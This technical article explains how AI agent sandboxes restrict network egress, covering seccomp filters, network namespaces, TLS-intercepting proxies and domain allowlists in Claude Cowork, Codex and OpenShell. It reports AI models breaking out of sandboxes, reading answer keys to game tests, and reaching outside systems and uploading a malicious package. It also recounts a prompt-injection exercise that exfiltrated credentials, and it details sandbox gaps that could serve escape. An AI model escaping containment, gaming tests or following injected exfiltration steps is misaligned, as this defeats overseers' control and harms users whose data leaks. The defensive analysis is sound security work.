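# Network egress control for AI agents in sandboxed virtual machines: system call blocking, TLS interception and domain allowlists

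## Why an agent's outbound traffic is restricted

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run commands, edit files and fetch web pages. Many agents write code and run it immediately, usually inside a sandbox, an environment with limited access to the computer around it. Egress is the network traffic that leaves the sandbox. Egress control limits which programs can send traffic, where they can send it and, in some systems, what it can contain.

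One common kind of sandbox is a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software with its own operating system. The system inside it is the guest, and the computer that runs it is the host. Claude Cowork, an agent for office work from the AI company Anthropic, runs its code in a guest on the user's desktop computer. The guest and host have separate kernels. A kernel is the core of an operating system and controls memory, files and network devices. Because the kernels are separate, a flaw in the guest's kernel does not directly compromise the host, according to Anthropic's deployment guide for its programming agent, Claude Code. The protection still depends on the hypervisor, the host software that runs the guest.

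A virtual machine keeps code away from the host's files, but by itself it does little to restrict network access. A guest with an ordinary internet connection can send out whatever the user has put in it for the agent to work with. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, which introduced a sandbox for Claude Code, warns that a subverted agent with an open connection could leak sensitive information, known as exfiltration, or download malware. It also argues that file and network limits need each other. Without network limits, the agent could send out the user's login keys, and without file limits, it could tamper with the system around it, escape the sandbox and regain network access.

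Prompt injection can make an agent go wrong in this way even if its software has no faults. In prompt injection, an agent follows instructions that someone has placed in content it reads. A language model receives its user's request and the text of a web page or file as one stream of words, with nothing that reliably separates instructions from material to be read. An agent may therefore act on a sentence addressed to it in a code repository's README file.

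### The path of an HTTPS request

Suppose a program in the guest fetches a page from example.com over HTTPS, the encrypted form of the web's protocol, with no restrictions.

The program has a domain name but needs an IP address to connect, so it first queries a DNS resolver, a server that returns the IP address for a name. This query already leaves the guest. An operator can withhold the resolver, which makes many programs fail at once, but this is a weak restriction because a program that already has the IP address can skip the lookup.

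To communicate, the program needs a socket, which it requests from the kernel through a system call. Linux man-pages' *socket(2)* defines this call as creating an endpoint for communication and returning a number that the program uses to refer to it. One argument selects the protocol family, and the choices include purely local communication between programs on the same machine. If the kernel refuses the call for internet sockets, it stops the program before it sends any data. This also blocks DNS lookups, which ordinarily need their own socket. If the kernel grants the socket, the program opens a connection to the server's address, on port 443 for HTTPS. This can still fail if the guest has no route to the outside or a firewall drops the packets.

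The two ends then set up encryption with TLS, the Transport Layer Security protocol. *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla, 2026) sets out the current order of messages. The client first sends a ClientHello, which contains a random number, the protocol versions and ciphers it offers, and usually its half of a key exchange. The ClientHello normally also includes the server's name, in the Server Name Indication (SNI) field. The server needs this name to pick the right certificate because several sites can share one IP address, according to the documentation of mitmproxy, a program for inspecting web traffic. The server replies with a ServerHello containing its own half of the exchange. Both ends can then compute the same keys, and they encrypt every later handshake message. A device on the path can therefore read the destination address, the port and, ordinarily,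 the server name, and it can cut the connection based on them. Otherwise, it can see only the size and timing of the encrypted data.

Encryption alone does not establish who is at the other end. To prove its identity, the server sends a certificate, which ties a public key to a domain name, and a signature over the handshake, made with the matching private key. Anyone can produce a certificate, so the client checks who signed it. The Internet Society's *TLS Basics* describes a certificate authority (CA) as a trusted third party that vouches for the authenticity of a server's public key. Signatures often form a chain, described in Apple's developer documentation, in which each certificate is signed with the key of the one above it, up to a certificate that the client trusts by default. The client's list of trusted authorities is its trust store. If the chain does not end there, or if the certificate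 covers a different name, a properly written client drops the connection.

The client sends the request only at this point. It specifies a page or function and includes headers, which may contain an API key (a secret string that identifies an account to a service). It sometimes also has a body, such as an uploaded file.

The most informative part of the exchange comes last and is encrypted, which complicates egress control. A party in the middle can read it only by acting as the server towards the client and as the client towards the server, which is how mitmproxy works. The certificate check exists to prevent this, so interception succeeds only where someone has added the interceptor's CA to the client's trust store. Doing that on a stranger's laptop would be an attack, but an agent's vendor can install the certificate in a guest virtual machine that it supplies.

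Operators usually control this traffic by sending it through a forward proxy, a program that makes requests on behalf of clients, rather than by monitoring packets. *CONNECT request method*, a page from the web documentation project MDN, describes how this works for HTTPS. The client sends the proxy a CONNECT request containing little more than a host and a port number. The proxy opens a connection to that host, then relays data in both directions without inspecting it. The client needs to reach only the proxy, which can do the name lookup and make the outside connection itself. The proxy can refuse a destination before any data reaches it. But the TLS handshake and certificate check still run between the client and the distant server, through the tunnel, so the proxy cannot tell a page view from the upload of a customer database. MDN warns operators to restrict CONNECT to known ports or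 a list of safe targets, because a tunnel can carry other kinds of traffic besides web pages.

### Three sources of risk

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in late May 2026, explains what these controls are for. Willison (2026), a software developer who often complains that sandbox makers document their products too thinly for outsiders to judge, called it a fantastic overview. However, Anthropic is describing its own products, and most of the figures come from its own data.

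Anthropic traces the risk to three sources. The first is user misuse, where a person maliciously or carelessly directs the agent to do something harmful, such as bypassing a check they find annoying or running a destructive command they do not understand. The second is model misbehaviour, where the agent takes a harmful action that nobody requested. Anthropic has seen Claude models break out of a sandbox to finish a task, search a project's version history for the answers to a coding test, and identify the benchmark they were taking in order to decrypt its answer key. The third is outside attackers, who reach the agent through files, tools or the network, using either prompt injection or conventional attacks on the software around the model.

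Better models may not put an end to misbehaviour. Anthropic reports that more capable models make fewer plain mistakes but are better at finding unexpected routes to a goal, often around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. Incidents that AI companies disclosed later in 2026 fit that description. In September Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models, working on security exercises, gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. In one incident Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software comes, and 15 systems installed it. Because these models had been instructed to attack something and ran without the safeguards of the released products, the incidents are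 better evidence of the harm a missing network boundary can allow than of how often an office assistant would do anything similar. Anthropic believes that none of the four would have occurred if the isolation had worked as intended. OpenAI (2026) reported a harder case in July, in which its models, in a test environment whose only outlet was a cache for software packages, exploited an unknown flaw in the cache software and reached the internet.

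The advantage of a network boundary is that it can block connections to unknown servers in the same way whether the attempt results from a user's carelessness, unexpected model behavior or an attacker's hidden instructions.

### What approval and training leave open

A vendor could try to do without such a boundary by having a person approve each action. Claude Code began that way, reading files freely but asking before it wrote to them, ran shell commands or used the network. Users approved roughly 93% of the prompts, according to Anthropic's usage data. That rate alone doesn't show inattention, because a perfectly attentive user would produce the same figure if 93% of the proposed actions were harmless, and Anthropic doesn't report how many harmful actions users approved. The evidence for inattention is Anthropic's observation, within weeks of launch, that people look less closely at each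 prompt as they see more of them. Experienced users auto-approve about twice as often as new users but also interrupt the agent more often while it is working, which suggests that some of them have moved from checking each step to watching for trouble.

Asking a person to approve each command also works only if that person understands the command. Programmers can usually judge a shell command, but the office workers for whom Anthropic built Cowork often cannot, even when they read it carefully. A sandbox reduces the number of approval requests because commands that stay within its limits no longer need individual consent. In Anthropic's internal use, the Claude Code sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%.

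Another option is to automate the judgement. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier model assesses each command before it runs and decides whether to approve it. It blocks only about 0.4% of harmless commands, but it misses about 17% of "overeager" actions, which go beyond what the user wanted. Training the main model to resist manipulation does better on the tests available. On a prompt injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts, in which the attacker adjusts to earlier failures. The higher rate is the relevant one when attackers can easily retry. The benchmark also doesn't test resistance to harmful instructions that come from the user.

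In February 2026, during an internal exercise at Anthropic, a researcher phished an employee with an email that looked like an ordinary request from a colleague to run something. The email included a prompt ready to paste into Claude Code. Most of the prompt read like routine setup instructions, but one step was to read a file of cloud credentials, encode the contents and send them to an outside address. Anthropic ran the prompt 25 times, and Claude exfiltrated the credentials in 24 of those runs.

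Anthropic explains that its model-level defences use the user's intention as their reference point. Here the user had typed the instruction, so a classifier had nothing anomalous to catch, and Anthropic thinks a human contractor with the same script would have done the same. This seems right, and it makes the result more worrying, because the defences could not detect the conditions under which they failed. The prompt that deceived the user could also have become poisoned content for other agents. When staff shared it on the company's internal chat, someone pointed out that some of Anthropic's own agents read that chat.

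The figure of 24 in 25 comes from repeating a single prompt, so it measures how reliably Claude followed that text. The success rate of phishing prompts in general could be far lower. Even for that one prompt, a sample of 25 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 80% to nearly 100%. Anthropic does not name the model version or report a comparison with other wordings. Only one employee was involved, which is enough to show that the deception is possible but not to estimate how often it would work.

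The exercise also did not test egress control. Anthropic concludes that only the environment could have stopped the attack, through network rules that block the upload whatever its purpose and file boundaries that keep the credentials out of reach. This conclusion is an inference from how such controls work. It is a good inference if the outside address is not on the allowlist, but it fails if the attacker could receive the data through a permitted destination.

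*Inside Claude Cowork*, a March 2026 analysis by the security company Pluto Security, groups Claude Cowork's network controls into three layers. The first denies programs in the guest direct access to the network. The second is a proxy that decrypts all HTTPS traffic, or only traffic to chosen hosts, using a short-lived certificate authority that the guest trusts. The third is a domain allowlist, which lets the agent reach only the host names on it.

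## The three layers as found in Claude Cowork

Pluto Security worked out the three layers by reverse engineering the macOS version of Cowork. Its researchers read log files, unpacked the desktop application's source, mounted the virtual machine's disk image and traced sessions from creation to deletion. They also had the agent run commands in the guest and recorded the output. Their account describes the product as of March 2026, and they have since corrected part of it.

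The disk image held few network restrictions. The guest runs Ubuntu Linux, and its firewall rule lists are empty and accept all traffic. A background service, coworkd, runs with full administrator (root) rights and without several optional protections. The researchers concluded that the security boundary is the virtual machine itself and that the network restrictions come from other components. One of these is a small program named sandbox-helper, whose function they could not determine.

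The evidence that direct network access is denied comes from two failed commands. The DNS lookup tool dig timed out and printed "socket(): Operation not permitted". The web client curl reported a connection reset when the agent tried to reach httpbin.org. Pluto Security inferred from both failures that programs in the guest cannot open a network socket at all, and attributed this to gVisor, Google's software for handling a program's system calls outside the host kernel.

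The evidence for interception comes from coworkd's log, which records a new certificate authority at each boot. The authority's private key stays in memory, and coworkd adds its certificate to the guest's trust store. Pluto Security first inferred from this that Anthropic could inspect all of the agent's HTTPS traffic, but withdrew the claim in its revised text after checking which certificates programs in the guest receive. Cowork's authority had signed only the certificate for api.anthropic.com, while GitHub, PyPI and the JavaScript package registry npm presented their genuine public certificates.

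To test the allowlist, the researchers had the agent fetch example.com with its WebFetch tool. The tool returned an EGRESS_BLOCKED error with a message that the "network egress proxy" had blocked the domain. This shows that a list exists and is enforced. But WebFetch is built into the agent, and its requests might take a different path from those of a program that the agent runs in the guest.

### The route of a request

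Suppose the agent runs pip, Python's package installer, to get a library from PyPI. Like every program in the guest, pip inherits environment variables, settings that a program receives when it starts. According to Pluto Security, these variables send web requests to port 3128 on localhost, meaning the guest itself, and most other traffic to port 1080. They also cover file transfer, Docker and Google's cloud tools.

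pip connects to port 3128 and sends a CONNECT request for pypi.org. The program listening on that port is socat, a simple relay, according to a process listing from inside the guest in Simon Willison's *Linux Container Environment Report* (simonw, 2026). The relay copies the request to a Unix socket, a channel between programs on the same machine, and a proxy at the other end checks pypi.org against the allowlist. According to Pluto Security, this check happens on the host. Because PyPI is on the list, the proxy opens the tunnel. pip receives PyPI's real certificate through the tunnel and can check it against its own bundled list of authorities, so it doesn't need Cowork's. The package file is on another host, files.pythonhosted.org, which needs its own tunnel and allowlist entry.

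A request to an unlisted site takes the same path as far as the proxy. curl requests a tunnel to httpbin.org, and the proxy refuses because the name is not on its list. The proxy does not need to look up the address, and it sends nothing to httpbin.org. The connection reset in the curl test fits a refusal at this point, but a fault in the relay could produce the same message, and the published output does not include the proxy's reply.

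Programs that ignore the proxy settings fail before they reach TLS. They have no DNS resolver of their own, because the proxy does the lookups. The default web client in Node, a system for running JavaScript, therefore stops with a name-lookup error, which a user could easily mistake for a broken internet connection.

### What refuses the socket

The curl test is evidence against a ban on all network sockets, because a connection that was reset must have had a socket. The proxy settings are also evidence against such a ban, because a program needs an ordinary internet socket even to reach port 3128 on its own machine. If the kernel refused all such sockets, it would block the approved route too.

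Examinations from early 2026 suggest a different mechanism. simonw asked Claude, running in Cowork, to write a report on its own environment. The report lists bubblewrap, a Linux tool that starts programs with a restricted view of the system, as the first process. One of bubblewrap's options gives those programs a separate network namespace, with its own network interfaces and routes. The report also lists two active seccomp filters, which are rules that the kernel applies to a process's system calls. A model's description of its own sandbox warrants some suspicion, and a commenter noticed that the report's diagram wrongly shows the virtual machine inside bubblewrap instead of the reverse. The process list and the filter count are more reliable, because Claude could read them directly from the system.

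*Reversing Claude CoWork*, an analysis of the application's compiled code that began in late January 2026, supports them. It found the same bubblewrap option and identified what the filters do. One blocks Unix sockets, and the other blocks vsock sockets, which connect a guest to its host. The program sandbox-helper installs the vsock filter, and this at least partly answers the question Pluto's researchers left open about that program.

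Neither filter blocks internet sockets. A program can still open one, but its network namespace has no route to the outside, so it can reach only the listeners on localhost. The socat relays start first and connect to the proxies through Unix sockets. The filter against Unix sockets takes effect afterwards, just before the agent starts, so the agent can use the relays but cannot open a Unix socket to anything else.

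Anthropic's sandbox for Claude Code, which uses the same open-source software, behaves this way. Anthropic describes its seccomp filter as an optional addition that blocks Unix sockets. The open-source project Apache Magpie reports in its troubleshooting guide that creating a Unix socket in this sandbox fails with "Operation not permitted", while creating an internet socket succeeds.

gVisor may still have a part in Cowork's networking. *A Review of Claude Cowork Virtualization*, based on the disk image, logs and readable text in the program files, found the name VZGvisorNetworking in the Mac application. It also found bubblewrap installed in the guest. gVisor includes a complete network stack, and gVisor's *Networking Guide* covers its use without the rest of the software. Other developers have built networks for virtual machines on it. One example is GNU Guix's *gvisor-tap-vsock* package,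 although nothing connects that package to Cowork.

The name therefore suggests that gVisor carries the guest's packets, not that it refuses system calls. The code containing the name runs on the Mac, but a program in the guest makes its system calls to the guest's own kernel, which simonw's listing identifies as a standard Ubuntu kernel. Only the resulting packets reach software on the Mac. Even the networking role is uncertain for some versions, because *Reversing Claude CoWork* found the virtual machine configured with Apple's ordinary address translation. Anthropic names gVisor as the container technology for code execution on claude.ai, its chat service, but does not say that Cowork uses it to filter system calls. Pluto Security repeated its "gVisor syscall filtering" description in a later article on Claude Managed Agents.

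Dig's error message, "Operation not permitted", is the one the known filters return, but they return it for Unix sockets, and dig normally opens an internet socket. Perhaps the March version had a broader filter, or dig asked for some other type of socket. Dig also timed out, which is odd if it never had a socket to wait on. A trace of dig's system calls would settle the matter, but the published output doesn't include one. On the present evidence, seccomp most likely caused the error, and the missing route in the network namespace is the main reason programs can't reach the network.

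### Where the proxies run

Pluto Security says the intercepting proxy runs on the host, which is probably wrong. The log it cites is a file on the Mac, but coworkd, the service that writes it, runs in the guest. The proxy also receives its traffic through a Unix socket, and a Unix socket cannot by itself connect a guest to its host.

The compiled code is better evidence. *Reversing Claude CoWork* reverse-engineers a copy of coworkd that Anthropic built on 18 January 2026. The program creates the certificate authority, adds it to the guest's trust store and listens for requests at the same socket path that Pluto's researchers saw in the log. It also uses goproxy, the open-source library whose default organisation name they found in the certificate for api.anthropic.com. In a comment on simonw's page, tfriedel, who had examined the Windows version, said that its proxy also runs inside the virtual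 machine.

Anthropic describes a "defensive" proxy inside the virtual machine, which intercepts requests to its API and passes only those carrying the session token issued to that machine. Anthropic says the proxy has to run there because a request's origin can be determined only inside the virtual machine. To Anthropic's servers, a request from Cowork looks like one from any other customer. The January code also checks tokens on requests to Anthropic's domains, so the proxy Anthropic describes is very likely the one in that code or a later version of it.

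Both accounts could be right if they describe different versions. The proxy would then have had to move from the guest to the host between January and March, and back by late May, when Anthropic published its description. No source reports either move.

The location of the allowlist proxy is harder to establish. Pluto Security points to two environment variables that give port numbers for a "host" proxy. *Reversing Claude CoWork* instead found the allowlist proxies in the guest, as part of the sandbox software that Cowork shares with Claude Code. These proxies check each request's domain and pass requests for Anthropic's domains to the intercepting proxy. All other permitted traffic leaves through the Mac's address translation, which does not inspect domain names.

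The word "host" may account for some of the disagreement. Anthropic explains that Claude Code's domain-checking proxy runs outside the sandbox. That normally means on the user's own computer. Cowork runs the same software inside a virtual machine, where "outside the sandbox" can mean outside bubblewrap but still inside the guest. A variable name carried over from Claude Code would then mislead anyone who read it as a reference to the Mac. This is an inference, but later documentation is consistent with it. Anthropic's *Network proxy*, for companies that run Claude Desktop with models from other cloud providers, explains that the allowlist applies inside the sandbox, before traffic reaches any company proxy.

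The blocked WebFetch request does not settle the question either. In later versions, WebFetch runs in the desktop application, which checks the allowlist on the host. If the March version did the same, the researchers did find a check on the host, but pip and curl traffic does not pass through it. This is less likely, because they describe the agent as running inside the virtual machine.

The difference matters if an attacker gains root access in the guest. The attacker can then tamper with a proxy that runs there, or avoid it by starting a program outside bubblewrap. In the January version, only address translation would have remained, and it forwards packets to any destination. A filter on the host would still work.

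One setting removes much of this arrangement without an attack. *Reversing Claude CoWork* found that if the allowlist contains only an asterisk, which allows every domain, coworkd in the January version skips bubblewrap and runs the agent directly under its own user account. That might explain tfriedel's report of a Windows guest that had open connections to outside addresses on port 443 and no separate namespaces. The comment does not mention the allowlist setting, so it is equally possible that the Windows version lacked this inner sandbox in February.

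### Six isolation mechanisms

In a caption to a diagram of Cowork's virtual machine, Anthropic divides six main isolation mechanisms by whether they would hold if the agent became root. Two operate outside the guest's kernel and would hold. The guest enforces the other four, which would not, and Anthropic has kept these "deliberately minimal because the outer layers carry the rest".

The article's prose does not list the six, but other statements narrow the possibilities. The hypervisor is almost certainly one of the outer two. The other may be the vsock channel, since Anthropic's comparison of its products says a "vsock + hypervisor boundary" guards the user's workspace. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* supplies three candidates for the guest's four: network egress filtering, system call restrictions and a separate user account for each session. The fourth could be Bubblewrap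 or the limits on shared folders.

Shared folders are difficult to classify. Anthropic states that the guest sees only the user's chosen workspace and a configuration folder. But in the version that *Reversing Claude CoWork* examined, the Mac shared the user's whole home directory with the virtual machine, and software in the guest hid everything except the approved folders. Under that design, the file boundary would belong with the guest's four mechanisms, and root could undo it. The same analysis describes six layers, from user accounts to seccomp, but all are inside the guest, so they cannot be Anthropic's six.

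If egress filtering is one of the guest's four controls, Anthropic's explanation is incomplete. A hypervisor does not determine which websites the guest may contact, so some other control on the host would have to do that for "the outer layers" to provide the protection. Anthropic's security overview, available on request through its Trust Center, may identify such a control.

### From the guest to the host, and then to the cloud

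Cowork's design has changed twice since its release. At first the agent loop, the program that sends the conversation to the model and carries out the resulting actions, ran in the guest along with everything else. Felix, an Anthropic employee who works on Cowork, described it on Hacker News as Claude Code's software inside a Linux virtual machine. Anthropic saw a security advantage in this design because no process outside the sandbox could exempt a command from it. Claude Code has such a process, which decides for each command whether to apply the sandbox, and a persuasive injected prompt or a tired user can get it to make an exception.

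Running the agent loop inside the virtual machine was also fragile, because the whole product stopped working if the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic therefore moved the agent loop to the host and left code execution in the guest. If the virtual machine fails now, shell commands stop working, but Claude can still answer the user and help find the fault. Anthropic judges that the move has minimal effect on security, since the virtual machine still confines the code that the agent runs.

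That is reasonable for pip and curl, but the agent's file tools and web fetches moved to the host too, where they depend on permission checks in the desktop application. Anthropic's *Security and data handling*, which covers the version for US government agencies, describes a single allowlist that governs both shell commands in the sandbox and web fetches on the host. Two pieces of software therefore have to apply the same list correctly.

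The other change moved most new work from the user's computer to Anthropic's servers. In June 2026, Anthropic's support article described only sessions on the user's device. By October, Cowork sessions ran on Anthropic's servers by default. Existing desktop deployments can still run locally, but on the individual Pro and Max plans, only tasks that users started on their device before 6 October 2026 can do so. The route that Pluto's researchers traced in March is the older, local one.

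Cloud sessions also make clear where traffic is filtered, which remains an open question for the desktop. Each session gets a temporary sandbox, and according to Anthropic, all of its outbound traffic passes through a proxy outside the sandbox that code inside cannot reconfigure or bypass. The proxy allows traffic only to destinations on the allowlist. By default, the sandbox cannot reach private network addresses, and for Enterprise organisations it has no network access at all.

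## Refusing direct network access: system call filters, gVisor and network namespaces

A network namespace probably does most of the system call blocking in Cowork that Pluto Security credited to gVisor. A system call filter, gVisor, a network namespace and a packet firewall can each leave a program without a connection, so they are easy to confuse.

System call blocking, in the strict sense, means that the kernel checks each call from a process against a filter attached to that process and refuses to carry out any call the filter forbids. The kernel then returns an error or ends the process. A filter that blocks the creation of internet sockets therefore acts before the kernel has any address, route or packet to handle.

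gVisor handles system calls instead of refusing them. When a program in gVisor requests a socket, it normally gets one, but gVisor creates it and the host's kernel never receives the request. gVisor deals with most calls this way, according to Anthropic's deployment guide, so hostile code would have to exploit gVisor before it could attack the real kernel. This protects the host's kernel, but it doesn't decide whether the program can reach the internet. That depends on the network connection that the operator gives to gVisor.

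A program in an empty network namespace can still create sockets, but it cannot connect to an outside address because the namespace has no route to one. The namespace has only a loopback interface, which carries traffic between programs inside it.

A packet firewall acts last, after the program has a socket and a route. It compares each packet with rules about addresses and ports. If it silently drops the packet, the program waits until it times out. If it rejects the packet, the program gets an error immediately.

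| Control | What it refuses | Component that refuses | Typical error in the program | Does it survive root access in the guest? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System call filter (seccomp) | Chosen calls, such as a request for a Unix socket | The kernel under the program | "Operation not permitted" | Only for processes already under the filter |
| gVisor | Only calls it doesn't implement | gVisor, outside the host's kernel | "Function not implemented", or an error from gVisor's own network stack | Yes, if gVisor runs on the host; no, if it runs inside the guest |
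| Network namespace | Any route to the outside | The guest's kernel | "Network is unreachable", or a failed name lookup | No, if another namespace in the guest has a route |
| Packet firewall | Packets that match a rule | The kernel that holds the rules, in the guest or on the host | A timeout or "Connection refused" | Only if it runs on the host |

The deployment guide also describes a stronger option, a virtual machine with no external network interface. The guest can reach the network only through a vsock channel to a proxy on the host. An attacker with root in the guest cannot gain direct network access by switching namespaces, because the guest's kernel has no external route.

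### How seccomp checks a call

Linux can block system calls with seccomp. Seccomp filters are small programs for the Berkeley Packet Filter (BPF), a virtual machine in the kernel originally built to filter network packets.

A process installs a filter on itself, usually just before it starts the program it wants to confine. The kernel accepts the filter only if the process has administrator rights in its namespace or has permanently given up the ability to gain new privileges. *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)*, from the Linux kernel documentation, explains that this condition stops ordinary users from imposing filters on programs with more privileges than their own. Otherwise, a user could make selected system calls fail inside a program that runs as root and exploit the resulting errors.

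From then on, the kernel prepares a 64-byte record for each call it has to check, and this record is the filter's only input. The record holds the call's number, a code for the processor architecture, the address of the instruction that made the call, and six 64-bit arguments (Perot, 2024, *Optimizing seccomp usage in gVisor*).

The filter examines the record using simple 8-byte instructions, each consisting of an operation, two jump distances and a constant (rahalkar.dev, *Seccomp-BPF*, 2026). A typical filter loads one 32-bit word, compares it with a constant, and jumps ahead by one distance if they match and by the other if they don't. Jumps go only forward and a filter can have at most 4,096 instructions, so it always finishes. BPF's registers hold 32 bits, so checking a whole 64-bit argument takes at least two loads.

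The filter ends by returning an action:

- **Allow** lets the kernel carry out the call. A variant also logs it, which helps developers find out which calls a program needs.
- **Error** skips the call and gives the program an error number of the developer's choice. Sandboxes often use EPERM, which programs print as "Operation not permitted".
- **Kill** ends the thread or the whole process without running the call.
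- **Trap** skips the call and sends the program a signal.
- **Trace** and **notify** pass the call to another process, which decides what happens.

If a process has several filters, the kernel runs all of them and applies the strictest result, so a later filter can remove permissions but can't restore them. Child processes inherit the filters and keep them when they start a different program, so an agent can't escape by having its shell run Python and Python run curl. A process also can't remove its own filter, even if it becomes root.

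### Why a filter cannot check the destination

The arguments in the record are only numbers, but these are enough to filter the call that creates a socket. The call's first argument gives the protocol family (1 for Unix sockets, 2 for IPv4, 10 for IPv6), and the other two give the socket's type and protocol. A filter can therefore permit one family and refuse another.

The `connect` system call takes a socket's number, a pointer to the destination address and the address's length. A BPF filter can't follow the pointer to read the address, so it can allow or forbid all connections but can't allow only those to a proxy on port 3128.

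The kernel's developers imposed this limit to prevent time-of-check to time-of-use races. If a filter could read the address, one thread of the program could make the call with a permitted address, and a second thread could overwrite that address after the filter had approved it but before the kernel used it. Earlier tools for intercepting system calls often had this weakness. Seccomp avoids it by checking only values that the program can no longer change.

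The limit can force developers to make a sandbox block more than they would like. One Rust sandbox library, whose source is on docs.rs, blocks every use of clone3, a newer system call for creating processes, because the options that would distinguish a harmless use from a dangerous one are behind a pointer.

The notify action gets around this by pausing the program and passing the call to a supervisor process, which can read the program's memory. *landstrip* (Sakkinen, 2026) uses such a supervisor to check the file paths of Unix sockets. The same race can occur here, so the Linux kernel documentation advises supervisors to copy the arguments into their own memory before deciding. Even that isn't enough if the supervisor then lets the original call continue, because the kernel reads the program's memory again. It is safer for the supervisor to open the connection itself, using its own copy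 of the address, and pass the connected socket to the program, which the interface allows.

### A short filter at work

The following filter is modeled on the one OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, uses when it sends traffic through a proxy. OpenAI's code can be read in Zerobox, a third-party sandbox that reuses it. AF_INET and AF_INET6 are the kernel's names for the IPv4 and IPv6 address families.

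```
if the architecture is not x86-64:
    kill the process
if the call is io_uring_setup:
    return the error EPERM
if the call is socket:
    if the family is AF_INET or AF_INET6:
        allow
    otherwise:
        return the error EPERM
for every other call:
    allow
```

Suppose a program requests an IPv4 socket. The architecture matches, the call is `socket`, and the first argument is 2, so the kernel creates the socket. The filter does not control where the program then connects. If the program runs in an empty network namespace, its attempt to connect fails with "Network is unreachable".

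If the program requests a Unix socket instead, the first argument is 1. The kernel returns EPERM, and no socket comes into existence.

Suppose a program inherits an open socket from its parent process and refers to it by the descriptor number 7. When the program calls write on descriptor 7, the filter allows the call and the data goes out. The filter can't distinguish this from writing to a file, because the record contains the number 7 but not what it refers to. An empty network namespace doesn't help either, because a socket stays in the namespace where a process created it.

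The fix is to close inherited descriptors before the untrusted program starts. OpenAI's developers identified the problem in August 2025, when they let sandboxed programs receive data on sockets. They considered the change safe because the filter stopped programs from opening new sockets, but noted that someone should check for inherited ones. When they later permitted two more calls for sending and receiving messages, they argued that it is better to keep dangerous descriptors away from the program. The argument is sound because Linux has many calls that can write to a socket, so a filter that blocks only some of them adds little protection.

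### Anthropic's sandbox-runtime

sandbox-runtime is the open-source software that Claude Code's sandbox shares with Cowork's inner sandbox. On Linux, according to Anthropic, each command runs in a separate network namespace with no connection to the user's network, and the optional seccomp filter blocks only Unix sockets. Grida's *Sandbox Runtime (srt)*, a third-party review of version 0.0.65, describes the same division.

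On Linux, a database driver that ignores the proxy settings fails with "Network is unreachable" or a name lookup error, according to Anthropic. These errors confirm that seccomp did not refuse the internet socket, because that would have produced "Operation not permitted". That message does appear on macOS, where the sandbox uses Apple's Seatbelt mechanism to block all connections except the one to the proxy.

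The namespace also blocks traffic that a web proxy wouldn't handle, such as ping, UDP (a connectionless protocol that DNS and video calls use) and HTTP/3, which runs over UDP. Each command has its own private localhost, so it can start a test server and connect to it, but it can't connect directly to a database that the user is running on the same computer.

The filter is optional, so Claude Code starts its sandbox even when the filter is missing. Sandboxed commands still can't reach the internet, but they can open Unix sockets, some of which lead out of the sandbox. The clearest example is WSL2, which runs Linux inside Windows. A Linux program starts a Windows program by sending a request to the Windows host through a Unix socket, so without the filter, a sandboxed command could start a Windows program outside the sandbox. Administrators who rely on this sandbox should therefore treat the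 filter as required.

The namespace has also failed because of a mistake in the code around it. Early versions of sandbox-runtime didn't properly enforce the network restrictions if the user's policy listed no allowed domains, according to GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing*. The bug therefore gave the least protection to users who most likely wanted no network access at all. Anthropic fixed it in version 0.0.16. A test that tried to reach the internet with an empty list would have caught it.

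### Codex and OpenShell

Codex turns network access off by default for the commands it runs. On Linux, it enforces this with bubblewrap and seccomp, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. OpenAI's *codex-linux-sandbox* describes two arrangements that both use an empty network namespace but have nearly opposite filters.

When the network is off, the filter blocks every socket family except Unix sockets. It also blocks the system calls for connecting a socket, listening on it and accepting connections, as the code in Zerobox shows. A program can still create a connected pair of Unix sockets to talk to its child processes. Some development tools need this, including cargo clippy, a Rust code checker that earlier versions of the filter broke.

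When a proxy is on, the filter refuses every socket family except IPv4 and IPv6. It allows those two because the command needs an internet socket to reach a relay on localhost. It refuses Unix sockets because the command might use them to bypass the relay. The relay works like the ones in Cowork and also starts before the filter takes effect. OpenAI added this mode in February 2026.

With the network off, Codex blocks internet access with both a system call filter and a network namespace, so a program that got past the filter would still have no route out. In proxy mode, the filter permits internet sockets, and only the namespace keeps them from reaching the outside.

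OpenShell is NVIDIA's sandbox for agents. Its network namespace contains one end of a virtual cable whose other end leads to the proxy. A program that ignores its proxy settings can still reach only the proxy, according to NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance*. The system call filter allows IPv4 and IPv6 sockets and refuses three other families, including vsock. It partly allows netlink, which programs use to query and configure the kernel's networking. A program can list its network interfaces, but changing them takes a privilege that the sandbox withholds. NVIDIA doesn't list Unix sockets as blocked, whereas Codex's proxy mode and sandbox-runtime with its filter installed both block them.

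OpenShell also applies its controls in a fixed order. It sets up the namespace first, because that takes administrator rights. It then moves the process into the namespace, gives up those rights, restricts the file system and installs the full seccomp filter. The full filter must come after the move because it blocks the system call that moves a process between namespaces.

Codex and Claude Code have to build their sandboxes without administrator rights. Bubblewrap does this with a user namespace, in which an ordinary process has administrator powers over its own sandbox but not over the rest of the computer. Ubuntu 24.04 restricts such namespaces by default, so the sandbox fails to start. Anthropic and OpenAI both recommend an AppArmor profile (a rule set for one program) that gives only bubblewrap the permission it needs. If the profile doesn't work, OpenAI's *Sandbox* gives the option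 of lifting the restriction for the whole computer, which is worse because it exposes more of the kernel to every other program.

### Gaps in system call filters

A filter that refuses only internet sockets leaves dozens of other socket families open. Some, such as vsock, carry traffic out by another route, and others expose complicated kernel code. The library on docs.rs blocks netlink sockets because of CVE-2024-1086, a flaw in the kernel's packet filter. It also blocks raw sockets, which let a program build its own packets.

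A network namespace isolates internet sockets and "abstract" Unix sockets, which have a name but no file. It doesn't isolate Unix sockets that have a path in the file system, and on most kernels it has not isolated vsock, which is why Cowork needs a separate filter against vsock sockets. The fix is to allow only the socket families that the program needs, as Codex does, so that any family added to Linux later is blocked by default.

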